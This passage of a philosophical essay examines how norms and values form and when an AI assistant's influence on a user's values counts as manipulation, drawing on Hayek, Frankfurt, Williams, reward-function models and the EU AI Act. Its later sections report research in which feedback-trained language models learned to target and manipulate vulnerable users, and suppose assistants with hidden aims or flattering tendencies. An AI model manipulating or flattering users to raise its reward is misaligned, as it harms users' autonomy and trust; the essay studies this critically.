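The economist Friedrich Hayek thought whole societies work this way. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, 2021), he wrote that large commercial societies became possible because rules of conduct grew up "among men who had little idea of what would be the consequence". He thought groups with useful rules, such as respect for property and contracts, prospered, and other groups copied them.

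Hayek also objected to dividing everything into the natural and the artificial, according to an excerpt in Contemporary Thinkers' *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967). A path across a field fits neither category, because it forms over a few years as each walker takes the shortest way to the next village, without anyone setting out to make it. If morals are like this, it is a mistake to ask who wrote them, and their origin is obscure partly because they never had an author.

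Critics of Hayek worry that his argument leads people to accept bad rules. Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* describes the danger of accepting rules merely because tradition produced them. Hayek's argument also doesn't cover rules that one party designs for everybody else. He trusted the sort of process in which many people try out different ways of talking about family duty, for example, and some catch on. A company writing one way of talking about it into an assistant with a billion users is closer to the central planning he opposed.

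But a planner can also imitate the spontaneous process that Hayek trusted. In *Hayek on Kinds of Order in Society*, he observed that people who understand the forces behind a spontaneous order can create the conditions in which one will form. A landowner can move a gate so that people walking to it wear a path where he wants one. A system that understood how customs form could do much the same by deciding which people meet, or which questions it asks them, and the resulting custom would look as though nobody had planned it.

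### Can people be wrong about something they made?

Content seems harder to lose sight of than origin or effects. If money exists only because people collectively accept it, as Searle argued, it would be strange if none of them knew what counted as money. The American philosopher Amie Thomasson worked this out as an argument in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003):

1. Money can exist only if people collectively accept some condition for being money, such as "notes that this bureau prints are money".
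2. In accepting the condition, they aren't describing a fact that was already there. Their acceptance makes it a fact.
3. So if they accept that meeting the condition is enough to make something money, it is enough, and they can't all be wrong about this.
4. It also follows that if there is any money, they can't all be completely ignorant of what makes something money.

People who treated cowry shells as money were right that the shells were money, because shared use made them money. Shared belief doesn't make claims about nature true in this way, so people who treated whales as fish were wrong about whales.

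Thomasson acknowledges that this covers only the conditions people accept as sufficient, and that they can be wrong about almost everything else. In *Social Entities*, she gives the example of a society that agrees that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is king. If a passing foreigner pulls it out unseen, the society's members have a king without knowing it. They may also believe that God makes men kings, when their own acceptance does. And people can accept money without knowing what it will do to their society. So her argument guarantees that people have some knowledge of an institution's content, but not of its origin, effects or reasons.

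Even knowledge of content can be very limited. People who accept the rule that anything the clearing system lists as paid is paid can't be wrong about that rule, but they can't tell from it what the system will list. Often only a few people know more. In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015), the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi points out that someone is a permanent resident of a country because certain officials, applying certain rules, consider her one, whatever the rest of society thinks. If software replaced the officials, there might be nobody who knew in detail how the rules worked.

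Thomasson's guarantee also doesn't cover social facts that nobody has to accept. A recession consists of people's buying, lending and hiring, so it depends on their beliefs, but not on any belief about recessions. In AD 33, according to the historian Tacitus, lenders in Rome called in their loans, debtors rushed to sell their land, and prices collapsed until the emperor Tiberius lent out 100 million sesterces without interest. If trade also shrank for long enough, Rome was in a recession, even though no Roman had the concept. Searle had claimed that all social facts depend on people having thoughts about them. Khalidi notes that by 2010 Searle had accepted recessions as an exception, but insisted that they are by-products of things people do accept, such as money.

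Thomasson makes a similar point about hiring. People who take part in a hiring or a promotion know what it is, but thousands of these decisions can add up to a system biased against women without anyone intending it or having a name for it. The change in Ana's society could be like this. Each daughter would know what she and her assistant had discussed, but it might take a historian to notice that the whole country had stopped expecting children to look after their parents.

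### What people think the rule is

According to theories of ideology, people can even be wrong about what their own standards are. An ideology, in this sense, is a set of shared ideas and habits that keeps an unfair arrangement going, often by making it look natural or deserved. In *What Are We Talking About?* (2005), the American philosopher Sally Haslanger explains how this could work by distinguishing the manifest concept, which people think they are using, from the operative concept, which actually guides what they do.

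Her main example is her son's school, where a pupil was officially "tardy" if he arrived after the 8:25 bell. One morning, when they were running late, her son told her not to worry, because his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet on Wednesdays until after the first period. In practice, nobody in his class was tardy on Wednesdays. Similarly, under her university's rules, students could get an "incomplete" for a course only if they had handed in 80% of the work. She asks us to suppose that lecturers often granted one for less, each believing that the others stuck to the rule. They would all know the official concept of an incomplete but be wrong about the one their university used.

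Haslanger thinks race and gender work like this on a much larger scale. Many people believe they are sorting one another by natural differences, but on her account they are assigning one another to social positions with different privileges.

This needn't contradict Thomasson, who allows that a group may accept things in practice without stating a principle. The lecturers' practice settles which students get an incomplete, so as a group they can't be wrong about that, but a lecturer who tried to explain the practice would get it wrong. Haslanger acknowledges that people could still argue about whether the written rule or the practice shows what an incomplete really is.

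The distinction also complicates Ana's seemingly simple new standard, that nobody owes care they did not agree to give. Suppose her friends praise a woman for setting boundaries when she turns down her mother, but call her unreliable when she turns down her manager. They think their standard is about consent, but in practice they put work before family. Ana could repeat the stated standard for years without noticing the difference. Anyone who pointed it out would need evidence of how her friends treat such cases, because a critic can just as easily be wrong about which standard people follow.

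### What would be new about AI?

The critic is largely right. It is normal for people not to know where the stories they live by came from or what effects they have. People often can't give the reasons for their norms, and they can even misdescribe a rule they follow every day. Those who worry about AI have to show that it would make the problem different or much worse, and they can point to four possible differences.

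One is that the author wouldn't share human life, so people would find it harder to guess what the author wanted. Thomasson discusses a thought experiment in which aliens make what we call pencils as devices for spying on us, and trick us into believing we make them ourselves, for writing. She replies that the makers of a thing still know what it is, but in this story the makers are the aliens. Nobody can be certain of being a maker, and she says parallel points apply to institutions. People might think they were keeping up their own custom while carrying out a design they knew nothing about.

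If the new values came about through drift, living by them without understanding them wouldn't be much of a change. No one designed the Tukanoans' manioc method, so it had no author whose life they could have shared. But if an AI system with its own aims designed the values, the situation would be fundamentally different, because the values would have a real author whose purposes people couldn't guess from their own. Religious believers have long thought they lived under such an author, but if they were wrong, humans wrote their rules. Today's language models fall somewhere in between, because they learned to write from people.

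Speed is a difference of degree, but it could matter a great deal. Suppose a custom causes an illness that takes 20 years to appear. If the custom lasts for centuries, people have many chances to notice that the villages that keep it are sicker than the others. If it changes every two years, people will have gone through ten versions before anyone falls ill, and they won't know which one caused the illness.

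Fast change also makes it riskier not to know the reasons behind a practice. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying a technique without understanding it works well only while circumstances stay the same. A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's post quotes the physician Hans Rosling on a case from the African district where he worked in 1981. Everybody there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the harvest failed and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields, and people became paralysed. Some families might have been too hungry for any explanation to stop them, but a family that knew about the risk of paralysis would have had a strong reason to keep some processed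 cassava back.

The third possible difference is that AI might keep a framework going regardless of how the framework affected the people living by it. The previous section questioned how much the old limit protected people. But the critic depends on that limit more than it seems, because Henrich and Hayek trust opaque traditions largely for their record. The Tukanoans had no theory of cyanide, but they had thousands of years of people eating manioc and staying healthy. A standard that an AI system introduced recently would have no such record. If companies kept whichever standards brought users back, a standard's survival would show only that it brought users back.

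This is also a matter of degree, since armies and rich temples have often kept alive doctrines that did their followers no good. It would become a difference in kind only if a framework could last even if the people living by it did not. A capable system could also do better than tradition. It could have told the Tukanoans about the cyanide and looked for a way to remove it that didn't take a quarter of the day.

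Finally, an AI system might have reasons that no human could follow even if it explained them. Some reasons are too long. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer had to work through nearly 2,000 cases. A person can follow any one of them, but checking them all would take most people too long. Such reasons differ only in degree from those in a thick law book, and people can divide the work of checking them.

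Other reasons might depend on concepts that people can't form, as a horse can't form the concept of money. These would differ in kind from the manioc case, which a chemist eventually explained to anyone interested, because nobody could explain them to people. It is hard to tell whether any such reasons exist, because if a person understood a proposed example, it wouldn't be one. The best evidence would be indirect, such as a system whose advice kept turning out well while every attempt to explain it failed.

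A system might also withhold reasons that people could understand. If the Naskapi ritual worked only because the hunters believed in it, a system that knew this and wanted them to eat would have a good reason not to tell them.

### A peasant and a citizen

Joan is an invented English peasant of about 1350. She wants to marry Will, but the priest says she can't, because Will's mother is her godmother. Canon law, the law of the medieval Church, really did forbid such marriages. The law was written in Latin, which Joan couldn't read.

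Leah lives in an imaginary future country where nearly everyone consults the same AI system before marrying. The system has advised her against marrying Sam. It doesn't forbid anything, but people think it's reckless to marry against its advice.

| | Joan | Leah |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Thinks the rule comes from God, when popes and councils made it | Knows that the advice comes from an AI system, but not how the system came to have its standards |
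| Effects | Neither she nor the Church knows the long-term effects | The system may be able to predict some of them |
| Content | Can learn the rule from the priest, but can't read the law | Knows that she should take the advice, but nobody can say in general which couples it will reject |
| Reasons | Can't read them, but could understand them if someone translated | May be unable to follow them in any language |

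Leah is better off in several ways. She can ask the system questions in her own language at any hour, and no church court will punish her for marrying Sam. Her society can also compare couples who took the advice with similar couples who didn't, and so find effects that Joan's society couldn't. Henrich has argued in later work that the Church's bans on marrying relatives gradually broke up Europe's clans and made its people more individualistic. If so, Joan was living through one of the largest social changes in European history, and scholars took centuries to propose the connection. Leah's society might notice a change like that within a few years, though by then the advice might have altered what people count as a good marriage.

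Joan's advantage over Leah is that she could quickly understand the Church's reasons, and so could anyone who wanted to argue with them. The Church taught that baptism is a second birth, which makes a godmother a kind of mother and her son a kind of brother. In 1520 Martin Luther, who had read the canon lawyers in Latin, dismissed this sort of kinship as nonsense, and that December he burned their books outside Wittenberg. Someone who wanted to challenge the system's reasons on Leah's behalf would first have to find out what they were.

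## When is it wrong to change someone's values?

Joan got her ideas about marriage from a priest, and Leah gets hers from a machine. Nobody invents such ideas for themselves. People learn what to admire and what to be ashamed of from parents, teachers and friends, long before they can choose. So premise 5 can't rule out all outside influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as living by motives that are not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". Almost everyone can accept that description because it leaves open the difficult question of which forces are manipulative or distorting.

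Three cases will help compare the answers. Felix is 14 and cares only about football. His English teacher, Mrs Bell, reads the class a poem about a boxer, lends him a book and argues with him about it, and by 17 he would rather read than play. Nina is a lonely first-year student. A religious group invites her to dinner, showers her with affection, keeps her up late at meetings, and gets her to move in and stop answering her parents' calls. A year later she would give its leader anything she owns. Ana's kind assistant has become her companion over three years of evenings, and she now thinks that nobody owes care they didn't agree to give.

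Most people would say that Mrs Bell did well and that the group did wrong, so a test that doesn't distinguish between them won't help much in Ana's case.

### Would she stand by it?

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* describes a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is the further wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him has a will he doesn't want. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that philosophers later used his account as a model of autonomy.

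This test identifies influences that leave people at odds with themselves. A man who watches videos until three in the morning and despises himself for it would fail. Felix, Nina and Ana all pass, Nina perhaps most easily, because she prays every night to become more devoted.

Critics also asked why a second-order desire should have special authority, since a person could want to be rid of that desire too, and so on without end. Frankfurt eventually answered that it is enough for people to be satisfied with their motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This answer stops the regress, but a skilled cult tries to produce the same satisfaction in its members.

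The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines an extreme example in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which contains fictional memoirs by humans whose values serve ants. In the first, the narrator is building a bridge for his colony when he hears a cry and runs to spear an anteater. He regards it as "evil incarnate" and cares more about killing it than about his own safety. Afterwards he feels deeply satisfied. In the second memoir, people farm anteaters and drop them beside the ant colonies for the pleasure of killing them, and they are sincerely sad when an anteater eats some ants before they can kill it.

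Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligent AI. The humans in the memoirs stand for the AI, and the ants stand for us. But the memoirs also suggest what it might be like to have installed values. The narrators love the ants and hate the anteaters, and they can't tell from their feelings that these values might have come from somewhere else.

Natural selection has done something a little like this to real people. It gave parents a love for their children that helps spread their genes, and parents who learn this don't usually love their children any less. So an installed value can be good for the person who has it. The ant-lovers' values are bad for them because of what they give up. In the first memoir, they never study disease, so when an unknown illness kills the colonies, they don't know what to do or whether they need to do anything.

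### How did she come by it?

John Christman, another American philosopher, argued that a person's autonomy depends on how she acquired her values. In his 1991 account, a desire is her own if she didn't resist the process of acquiring it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection on that process must also be reasonably rational, and nothing in the process can have impaired her reflection.

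Felix passes the test, because he would probably laugh if Mrs Bell told him at 17 that she had picked the boxing poem to catch his interest. Nina didn't resist either, but that doesn't count because the group kept her tired and away from anyone who might have disagreed.

Ana's result is less clear. Suppose she learns that her assistant talked about loads and boundaries because other users had rated that kind of talk highly. She might be indignant, or she might say that those users were right, since she is rested and clear-headed and still argues with her sister. But she would be judging the process partly by the standard it gave her. Asking what her earlier self would have thought wouldn't solve this, because Felix at 14 would have been appalled to hear that he would give up football for poetry.

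Gerald Dworkin required "procedural independence" for autonomy, meaning reflection free of manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that such theories are attractive partly because they don't restrict what an autonomous person may value. A woman who enters a convent after years of thought can count as autonomous, even though her days look much like Nina's. But applying the theory requires knowing which conditioning is unacceptable, which was the original question.

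In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined one suspicious way that preferences can form. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because a person's wants shrink to fit her options without her noticing. He distinguished this from learning, and from deliberately training oneself to want less. One way to tell whether a preference came from adaptation or learning is to bring the option back. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as it can reach them, it hadn't learned that they were sour.

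Nina decided that her old friends were shallow only after she had lost them, and a month at home with them might revive her affection. Felix hasn't lost any options, since he could still play football on Saturday. Ana may have sour grapes that have little to do with her assistant. She was exhausted and bound to fail by her old standard, so giving it up was a relief. If her sister moved in and shared the work, Ana might want her father at home again. If she still didn't want him there, Elster's check would give no reason to suspect her new standard.

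Healthy changes can also look suspect under Elster's test. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has adapted to having fewer options, but few people would want to talk her out of it.

### Influence she can't see

Another approach looks at what the influencer did. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion takes away their options, but both happen in the open. Lying is one form of manipulation, and playing on someone's fears can be another. Susser and colleagues think that a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly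 is, because it is meant to work without the diner noticing.

Nina's case fits this definition well, since the group used warmth to recruit lonely students. Mrs Bell's case comes closer than one might expect, because she chose the boxing poem on purpose and didn't say why. But Felix could have found out by asking, and liking boxing isn't a weakness in how he makes decisions.

In Ana's case, the answer depends on why her assistant talked as it did, which she can't observe. If a chain of nursing homes paid for the assistant's choice of words, the chain manipulated her. If the assistant had a hidden aim of its own, it manipulated her too. Nobody manipulated her if the change was drift.

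Even so, the harm that Susser and colleagues describe can occur. They argue that manipulation harms people even when it makes them healthier or richer, because it leaves them unable to understand why they act as they do. They compare this to losing a lifelong bad habit overnight, which would make a person glad but might also leave them confused and suspicious. Ana could find her own actions just as hard to understand if her standard had drifted. A company that could have noticed the drift but didn't look might then be negligent rather than manipulative, much as a builder can be at fault for a collapse that nobody wanted.

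Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation could be justified if it were the only way to save someone's life, although they expect such cases to be rare.

### Can a power vouch for itself?

The people who shaped someone's values may defend themselves by pointing out that she approves. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, explains why her approval may be worth little, though its subject is the state. A government that rules by terror has become part of the problem that governments exist to solve, so it owes its subjects a justification. But a government can also drill people into accepting its justification. Williams therefore proposed what he called the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced the acceptance.

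By this principle, Nina's praise for her leader is not evidence in his favour. But the principle also seems to count against parents and schools. Parents decide when a child goes to bed, and they also raise her to think that parents should decide such things. The state required most citizens of democracies to attend school, where they learned to approve of democracy. Williams thought the principle sound but admitted that it is hard to say what counts as "produced by" a power.

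He had given a narrower version in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness*. Aytac (2021) quotes it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. If a person learns that the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it, she has no reason to keep accepting it. Aytac explains the fault as a kind of circular reasoning. Pupils, for example, believe their instructors' claim that the system is just, and they trust the instructors because the system gave those instructors their authority. The pupils have no independent way to check either belief.

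The word "sole" exempts most parents and schools. A six-year-old girl accepts her bedtime because her parents insist on it, but by 20 she has seen how other families live and knows how she feels when she sleeps too little. A school that teaches children to read also lets them find out what its critics think.

In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes Williams's test as the counterfactual question of whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. That is easier to imagine for an adult than for a child, because we can picture Nina without the group, but Felix would hardly be the same person if no adult had ever influenced him.

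Aytac thinks the principle still condemns too much. Suppose a state uses force against a minority, and members of the majority approve of the state because that use of force has become part of their identity. The state's power produced their approval, but the state didn't coerce them. Aytac regards this as a bias, not domination, and would revise the principle so that it applies only to domination.

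That may be sensible for a theory of states, but it would make the principle less useful for thinking about AI, because a system could produce approval of itself without coercing anyone. A girl might consult an assistant from the age of six, including about which books to trust and whether assistants are good for children, and warmly approve of it at 20. She may be right, but her approval is weak evidence until she has some source of judgement that the assistant hasn't shaped.

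For individuals, these cases suggest that the part of premise 5 about contesting values matters more than the part about interpreting them. Felix can't explain why certain lines move him, and this doesn't harm him. But he can give up poetry whenever he likes, and his brother thinks it is a waste of time. The group has taken both of these protections away from Nina.

### Old birds and poultry-keepers

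The novelist C. S. Lewis thought the answer depended on whether those who shape other people's values believe they are bound by the same values. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he compared traditional teachers, who passed on a morality they believed bound them too, to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". He feared a future group of "conditioners" who would have the power to decide what all later generations valued and would recognise no morality above their own wishes. They would shape people as a poultry-keeper shapes chickens, "for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

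Mrs Bell is like the old bird because she loves the poems she teaches, while a company that adjusts an assistant's moral vocabulary to bring users back is like the poultry-keeper. The comparison works less well for cults, since the leader of Nina's group may sincerely believe what he teaches and live by the same rules. Even if he does, Nina has still lost sleep and been cut off from her parents.

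The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic objection. C. S. Lewis believed in an objective morality that binds teacher and pupil alike. Without one, his argument would imply that all parents who teach their children values, such as bravery, are only imposing their own wishes. Parents couldn't avoid this by helping children follow the children's own values, because small children don't have settled values yet. Carlsmith describes children as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and thinks adults remain partly clay too. Friends, lovers and artists all change what other people care about.

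Carlsmith concludes that how people influence each other matters, whether or not morality is objective. It matters whether a person consents, understands what she is getting into, and is free to refuse. Carlsmith would be happy for someone to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his neurons. Even if some values were objectively true, it would be wrong to pin people down and rewrite their brains until they held those values.

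By these standards, Ana is in a worse position than a person who asks a friend to talk her out of her scruples. She agreed to talk about her father's illness but didn't know that this could change her idea of a good daughter. Felix didn't consent either, since he had to be at school, but somebody has to decide what a 14-year-old reads.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between changing a person's values and influencing which people will exist. Altering the brain of a woman who loves paperclips overrides what she wants, but creating a new person who loves joy overrides no wishes of his, because he had none before. The distinction matters for slow cultural changes, which may replace one generation's values without changing any one person's mind. Such changes can still be harmful, as in Carlsmith's example of a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself.

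### Which values should keep the score?

Engineers face a more exact form of this problem, because they usually train an AI system to maximise some score. Suppose Ana keeps her old values if the assistant leaves her alone, and her life scores 6 by them. If the assistant influences her, her life scores 2 by her old values and 10 by her new ones.

The assistant should leave her alone if we judge by her old values, because her life scores 6 without its influence and 2 with it. If we judge by the values she ends up with, it should influence her, because the influenced life scores 10. Averaging the old and new scores for the influenced life gives 6, which is a tie. But the two scales may not be comparable, since a 10 means little if the new values are very easy to satisfy.

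*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of cases in which an AI system can change a person's values. In the standard model, one fixed reward function scores each step the system takes. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which the system's actions can change, so the same step can have different scores. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

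They compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies them to Ana, on the assumption that each score builds up evenly over her life and that her new values would give the uninfluenced life a 3. Here *f* is the fraction of the influenced life that she lives before her values change.

| Objective | Values that do the scoring | Left alone | Influenced | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
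| Initial reward | Those she starts with | 6 | 2 | Leave her alone |
| Final reward | Those she ends with | 6 | 10 | Influence her |
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | 6 | 10 − 8*f* | Influence her if *f* is below ½ |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | 6 | 2 | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, with influence on them ruled out | 6 | Not allowed | Leave her alone |
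| Myopic reward | Her present ones, for the next step only | At a rate of 6 | At a rate of 2 | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | 6 (old) or 3 (new) | 2 (old) or 10 (new) | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | 6 (old) and 3 (new) | 2 (old) and 10 (new) | Leave her alone, since her old values object |

Five of the eight objectives leave Ana alone, but each of them goes wrong in other cases. An assistant that follows a person's initial values will entrench them, even if she would have outgrown them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable. The natural shifts objective has the same fault in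 this example, because without the AI he would have gone on longing to be a poet.

A system that plans only one step ahead can still do damage if influencing someone raises its reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets the click now and loses the reader's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may accept a loss now to change someone's values for a later gain. Suppose it can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them. The first exposure scores -100 points but converts him, and each later one scores 100, so his total is positive from the third exposure onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two sets of values and a permanent switch between them. If the person's average score after the switch can be higher than any average available without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the switch. Ana's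 average would be 10 with the switch and 6 without it, so such a system would change her values as long as she had enough years left to enjoy the new ones.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the objectives that allow any influence. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could have. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one for which any alternative that is better by some of those values is worse by others. A tutor could go ahead if all of Felix's possible selves would be grateful. But an objection from any possible self stops the system, so it can do nothing in Bob's case.

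Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also argue that common training methods already resemble some of the riskier objectives. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is close to final reward because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. This could help explain why chatbots flatter their users. The comparison between training methods and objectives depends on simplifications, and the paper's examples are tiny imaginary worlds, so the results don't show how often real systems change anyone's values.

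A later paper by Carroll and others, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), provided some evidence from language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick out and manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and others, answers the theoretical problem by suggesting that we give up the search for the right preferences to maximise and instead hold each system to standards that suit its role and that the people affected would agree on. Good doctors already work roughly like this. They follow rules about consent even when breaking them would please the patient, and they don't maximise either her first wishes or her eventual gratitude. An assistant held to such standards might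 have to tell Ana that "boundaries" is one way of looking at her situation and that many people see it differently. This seems more promising than a ninth formula, but people who disagree about what daughters owe will also disagree about the assistant's role.

### Changes worth having

The same three numbers could describe a change that almost everyone now welcomes. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. In 1788 he published a pamphlet against the slave trade and confessed his shame at his part in it. Suppose his life would have scored 6 by a slave trader's values if he had kept them, while his actual life scored 2 by those values and 10 by his later ones. An assistant acting on his original values would have helped him buy slaves.

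Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that changing the story about Bob without changing the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Anyone who wants to approve of Newton's change and condemn Nina's has to look at what the values are and how each person came to hold them. The abolitionists worked on people's feelings, most famously with a diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. But their opponents could answer them in print and in Parliament, and nobody deprived the public of sleep.

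In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The student can't yet see what is so good about it, and she may need the prospect of a good grade to get through the first few symphonies. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she will grasp properly only later. If people could rationally pursue only what they already valued, the student's effort and much of education would make no sense.

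Aspiration also explains how a person can help to make her own values even though they come from outside. Felix helped to make his when he finished the first book and went back to Mrs Bell for a harder one. Ana had no part in changing hers, because she never set out to become someone who could put her father in a home.

But aspiration can't be the only test. Nina worked harder at her new values than Felix did at his, and many good changes come to people who weren't looking for them. A man who moves next door to a family he was brought up to despise may find after a few years that he likes them. An AI assistant could help with both kinds of change, by encouraging the music student through her tenth symphony or by telling the man about his neighbours' religion. An assistant that avoided all influence on values, as the constrained objective requires, would have to refuse to help either of them.

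### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

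If Nina's group used a chatbot to find lonely students and talk them out of their savings, it would very probably break this law. The company behind the chatbot couldn't defend itself by showing that it meant no harm, because the Act's preamble says that an intention to cause significant harm isn't necessary.

Manipulating people for their own good is mostly legal. Susser and colleagues count the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself, but the Act covers only manipulation that involves significant harm of other kinds, such as damage to someone's health or finances. A system that secretly manipulated a man into exercising more would probably be legal.

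The Act also protects decisions rather than values. Ana's assistant told her the truth, so she was well informed when she chose the nursing home. A lawyer for her sister would have to prove that the assistant had used a manipulative technique, that Ana would otherwise have decided differently, and that somebody had suffered significant harm. Ana would probably testify for the company. If a chain of nursing homes had paid to influence the assistant's choice of words, the lawyer might have a stronger case under the EU's older consumer law, which bans companies from passing off paid promotion as editorial content.

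## Can people contest a framework whose reasons they cannot follow?

Suppose Ana's sister, Rosa, gives up on the lawyers, moves their father from the nursing home to her flat, and leaves her job to look after him. She applies for a carer's allowance. In her imaginary country, an AI system writes the criteria for the allowance and revises them every month. Its only goal, set by Parliament, is to prevent as many days in hospital as it can with the money available. Rosa gets a letter saying that paying her would not improve expected outcomes enough.

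The letter doesn't mention that her devotion counted against her. The allowance prevents the most hospital days when it goes to people who would otherwise stop providing care, such as a reluctant son or a tired neighbour. A daughter who has already left her job will probably carry on unpaid, so paying her changes little. The system has no explicit rule to this effect. It uses several hundred facts to predict what each applicant would do with and without the money, and it pays those for whom the difference is largest. Retailers already use the same method to avoid sending discount vouchers to customers who would have bought anyway.

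### How an institution decides what counts as a reason

The American sociologists Roger Friedland and Robert Alford argued in a 1991 essay, *Bringing Society Back In*, that each major institution of Western society has its own logic. An institutional logic consists of the rules, practices and assumptions that determine what counts as a good reason or result in an institution. Families run on loyalty and need, markets on price, and state bureaucracies on general rules that treat individual cases alike. Friedland and Alford thought these logics often conflict, and that people use one against another. Tenants who call housing a right, for example, are resisting the logic of the market.

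Within a family, "He's my father" is reason enough to care for someone. It meant less to the office that used to run the allowance, which paid anyone who could prove 35 hours of care a week and a low income. Under the AI system, the only good reason to pay Rosa is that the money would change what she does, so neither her relationship to her father nor her hours of care count.

People who depend on an institution learn what it rewards. Advisers at a local charity might notice that hesitant applicants do better, and warn their clients not to sound too devoted. After ten years, many families might think that a sensible daughter negotiates before she starts helping, and that care freely given needs no support. This change in values would be drift, because Parliament wanted fewer days in hospital and never discussed what daughters owe their fathers. It could happen even if everybody disliked the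 system.

### Reading a model, understanding a rule and changing it

Rosa's member of parliament demands an "explainable" system. This could mean that engineers can trace which of the model's internal calculations lowered Rosa's score. But they might do that for thousands of applicants and still not know what general rule the calculations add up to. A model that nobody can read, on the other hand, might propose a short rule, such as "pay anyone who gives 35 hours of care a week". People could understand that rule without knowing how the model works inside, just as they can understand a law without reading the brains of the legislators who wrote it.

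People can understand a rule and still lack the power to change it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments of benefits, used simple arithmetic. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income she had reported when claiming. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had claimed. She then had to find old payslips or repay the money. Critics pointed out the mistake early on, but the government kept using the method until 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

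People can also have power over a system without understanding it. Parliament could abolish Rosa's allowance system tomorrow without being able to explain any of the system's decisions, as long as somebody still knew how to run the one it replaced.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

The best-known argument that opaque systems shouldn't govern comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. Danaher, an Irish legal scholar, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He isn't describing machines that seize power, and he sets aside complaints about secretly collected data. His concern is that human reason may be unable to grasp the basis of public decisions. He argues as follows:

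1. A legitimate public decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's scope to do either.
3. So increasing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher bases the first premise on David Estlund's case against rule by the wise. Estlund argued that even if some people know better than others which policies are best, that alone doesn't entitle them to rule. They would also need to justify their power in terms that the people under it could understand.

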